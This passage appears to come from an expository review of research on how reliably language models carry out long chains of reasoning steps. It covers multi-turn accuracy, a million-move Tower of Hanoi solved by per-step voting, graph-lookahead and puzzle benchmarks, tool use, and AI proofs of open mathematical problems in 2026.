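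Unlike the ordinary models, Qwen3 models with thinking turned on kept about the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards success instead of a likely continuation, and the setup removes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns from the context also helped the ordinary models, which supports giving a model only the current state.

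This doesn't settle what happens in the Tower of Hanoi test, where the model writes all its moves in one answer, so its earlier mistakes and the reasoning behind them remain in its context.

The researchers also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, none of the large models they tried managed more than six. DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These figures are impressive for reliability, but they aren't counts of reasoning steps, because numbers can be added in any order. A model could sum them in groups and combine the results, and the researchers acknowledge that the task could in theory be parallelised.

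### A million moves, one call at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't produce a long chain of thought as reasoning models do, and made a separate call to it for each move.

Every prompt contained the rules of the puzzle, the current arrangement of disks, the previous move, and a procedure for choosing the next move. The procedure told the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved that disk, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The model replied with a move and the arrangement that would result.

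A program did everything else. It requested at least three answers for each move and accepted the first one to lead every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, including arrangements with a disk missing. It then passed the accepted arrangement to the next call. The program ran for a set number of moves, so stopping did not depend on the model's output.

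Suppose the right answer comes up with probability p and a single wrong answer takes all the remaining probability. Waiting for a lead of k votes then selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 moves, so without voting it would make about 1,000 mistakes in a million moves. With a lead of three votes, the formula gives about one wrong decision in a billion, so a run of a million moves should almost always succeed. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

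Voting takes this little compute only because each call covers one move. If each call covered m moves, it would get them all right with probability p^m, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the compute needed would grow exponentially with m. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority votes over complete answers.

The mistakes weren't fully independent here either. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and in the sample answers Meyerson and colleagues print, the model misread the list of disks on a peg and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Discarding long and malformed answers helped most with these correlated mistakes, because it left fewer moves where the first two answers were both wrong.

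The researchers supplied the method and decided what counted as a step. The program stored the state, repeated the step, corrected errors and ended the run. The model only had to apply a two-part rule to an arrangement of disks, and its error rate stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. The experiment is strong evidence that a system can repeat a step a million times if the model can do that step reliably, but little evidence that a model could find the step or keep the process going by itself. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) also attributes the result to calling the model for one step at a time and voting on each step. The design resembles the Markovian Thinker's restarts, except that the model in that system also had to select what to carry forward.

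In a preliminary test on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had the model help choose the steps instead of only carrying them out. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts and combined them. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini reached 100% accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers, though this task is much smaller than the Tower of Hanoi.

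### Other puzzles and newer models

The Tower of Hanoi is an awkward test because its solutions grow exponentially with the number of disks. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses graph problems that a program can solve in time proportional to their size. The model has to find a path between two nodes, or give the next step of a proof built from the same kind of graph. The paper measures difficulty by lookahead, as Saparov and colleagues did in their search experiment.

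On the hard section of an existing graph benchmark, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o. But Rameshkumar and colleagues calculate that the average lookahead in that section is below about 1.8. Their own problems have lookaheads from 2 to 800, and the models' accuracy dropped abruptly once the problems became complex enough. It also dropped sharply on long chains with no branches, where the model only has to follow one arrow after another. All of their problems have solutions, so the objection to River Crossing doesn't apply.

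Problems with larger lookaheads also have larger graphs, which makes the text longer. The researchers conclude that the models can't generalise beyond the complexity typical of their training data, but those data are unknown, and the researchers infer their complexity from public collections of graphs and proofs. Most of the real-world examples they examined fell within the range where the models succeed.

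*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six newer models on nine puzzles with up to six levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. The average pass rate across all six models fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels.

The results on individual puzzles don't seem to reflect a single limit on the number of steps. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems at the sixth level but failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved. DeepSeek was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube. Four of the six models, including Gemini, failed even the easiest Sudoku. A higher level also means different things in different puzzles, such as more disks in one and more clauses in another. Answers in the wrong format counted as failures.

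If a Tower of Hanoi solver uses the right algorithm but gets one move in 200 wrong, its accuracy still collapses within a few added disks, as the table above shows. An abrupt drop therefore doesn't by itself suggest pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues argue that it does, because genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually. But their paper also gives the pⁿ formula for the Tower of Hanoi and says that it leads to sharp collapse.

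Giving the models a tool raises their accuracy far more than giving them a longer chain of thought. *When extended reasoning fails*, a 2026 conference presentation covering 12 models and eight tasks, reports accuracy of 17% to 42% with written reasoning and 76% to 94% when the model delegated the work to a tool. For o3-mini, the figures were 42.1% and 94.2%. Fine-tuning added only 0.9 points and a prompt to reason for longer added 0.8, which the presenters take as proof of a limit in the architecture. Two failed remedies are weak evidence of such a limit, especially since reinforcement learning on ScaleLogic did extend the depth a model could handle, though only over a bounded range.

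GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues tested a newer one, GPT-6.1, but their mazes had short solutions. We can't tell from any of these tests where the best models of late 2026 would fail.

### The mathematical results of 2026

AI systems proved major open problems in mathematics and computer science in 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes two of OpenAI's results. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. The other shows that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. The first proof also has a formal version for Lean, a program that checks every inference. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to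 find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

These results show that AI systems can produce long, exact arguments, since a formal proof with even one invalid inference fails the check. They also show that these systems can do more than reproduce solutions from their training data, because nobody had proved these theorems before. A model's failure on a 24-move checkers puzzle therefore can't reflect a general limit on AI reasoning.

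But the proofs don't show whether the models can solve problems deeper than those they trained on, because the training data are unknown, as they were for the maze scores. If the models trained on arguments with thousands of dependent steps, a new proof with several hundred would be within the depth they trained on, even if its ideas were original. A proof's length is also a poor measure of its depth, because many of its lemmas may not depend on one another.

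The Navier–Stokes result also came from thousands of agents, not from a single model's answer. A system that makes many attempts and can check them may succeed even if most of them fail. Similarly, a system solved the 20-disk tower even though its model made a mistake about once in every 1,000 moves.
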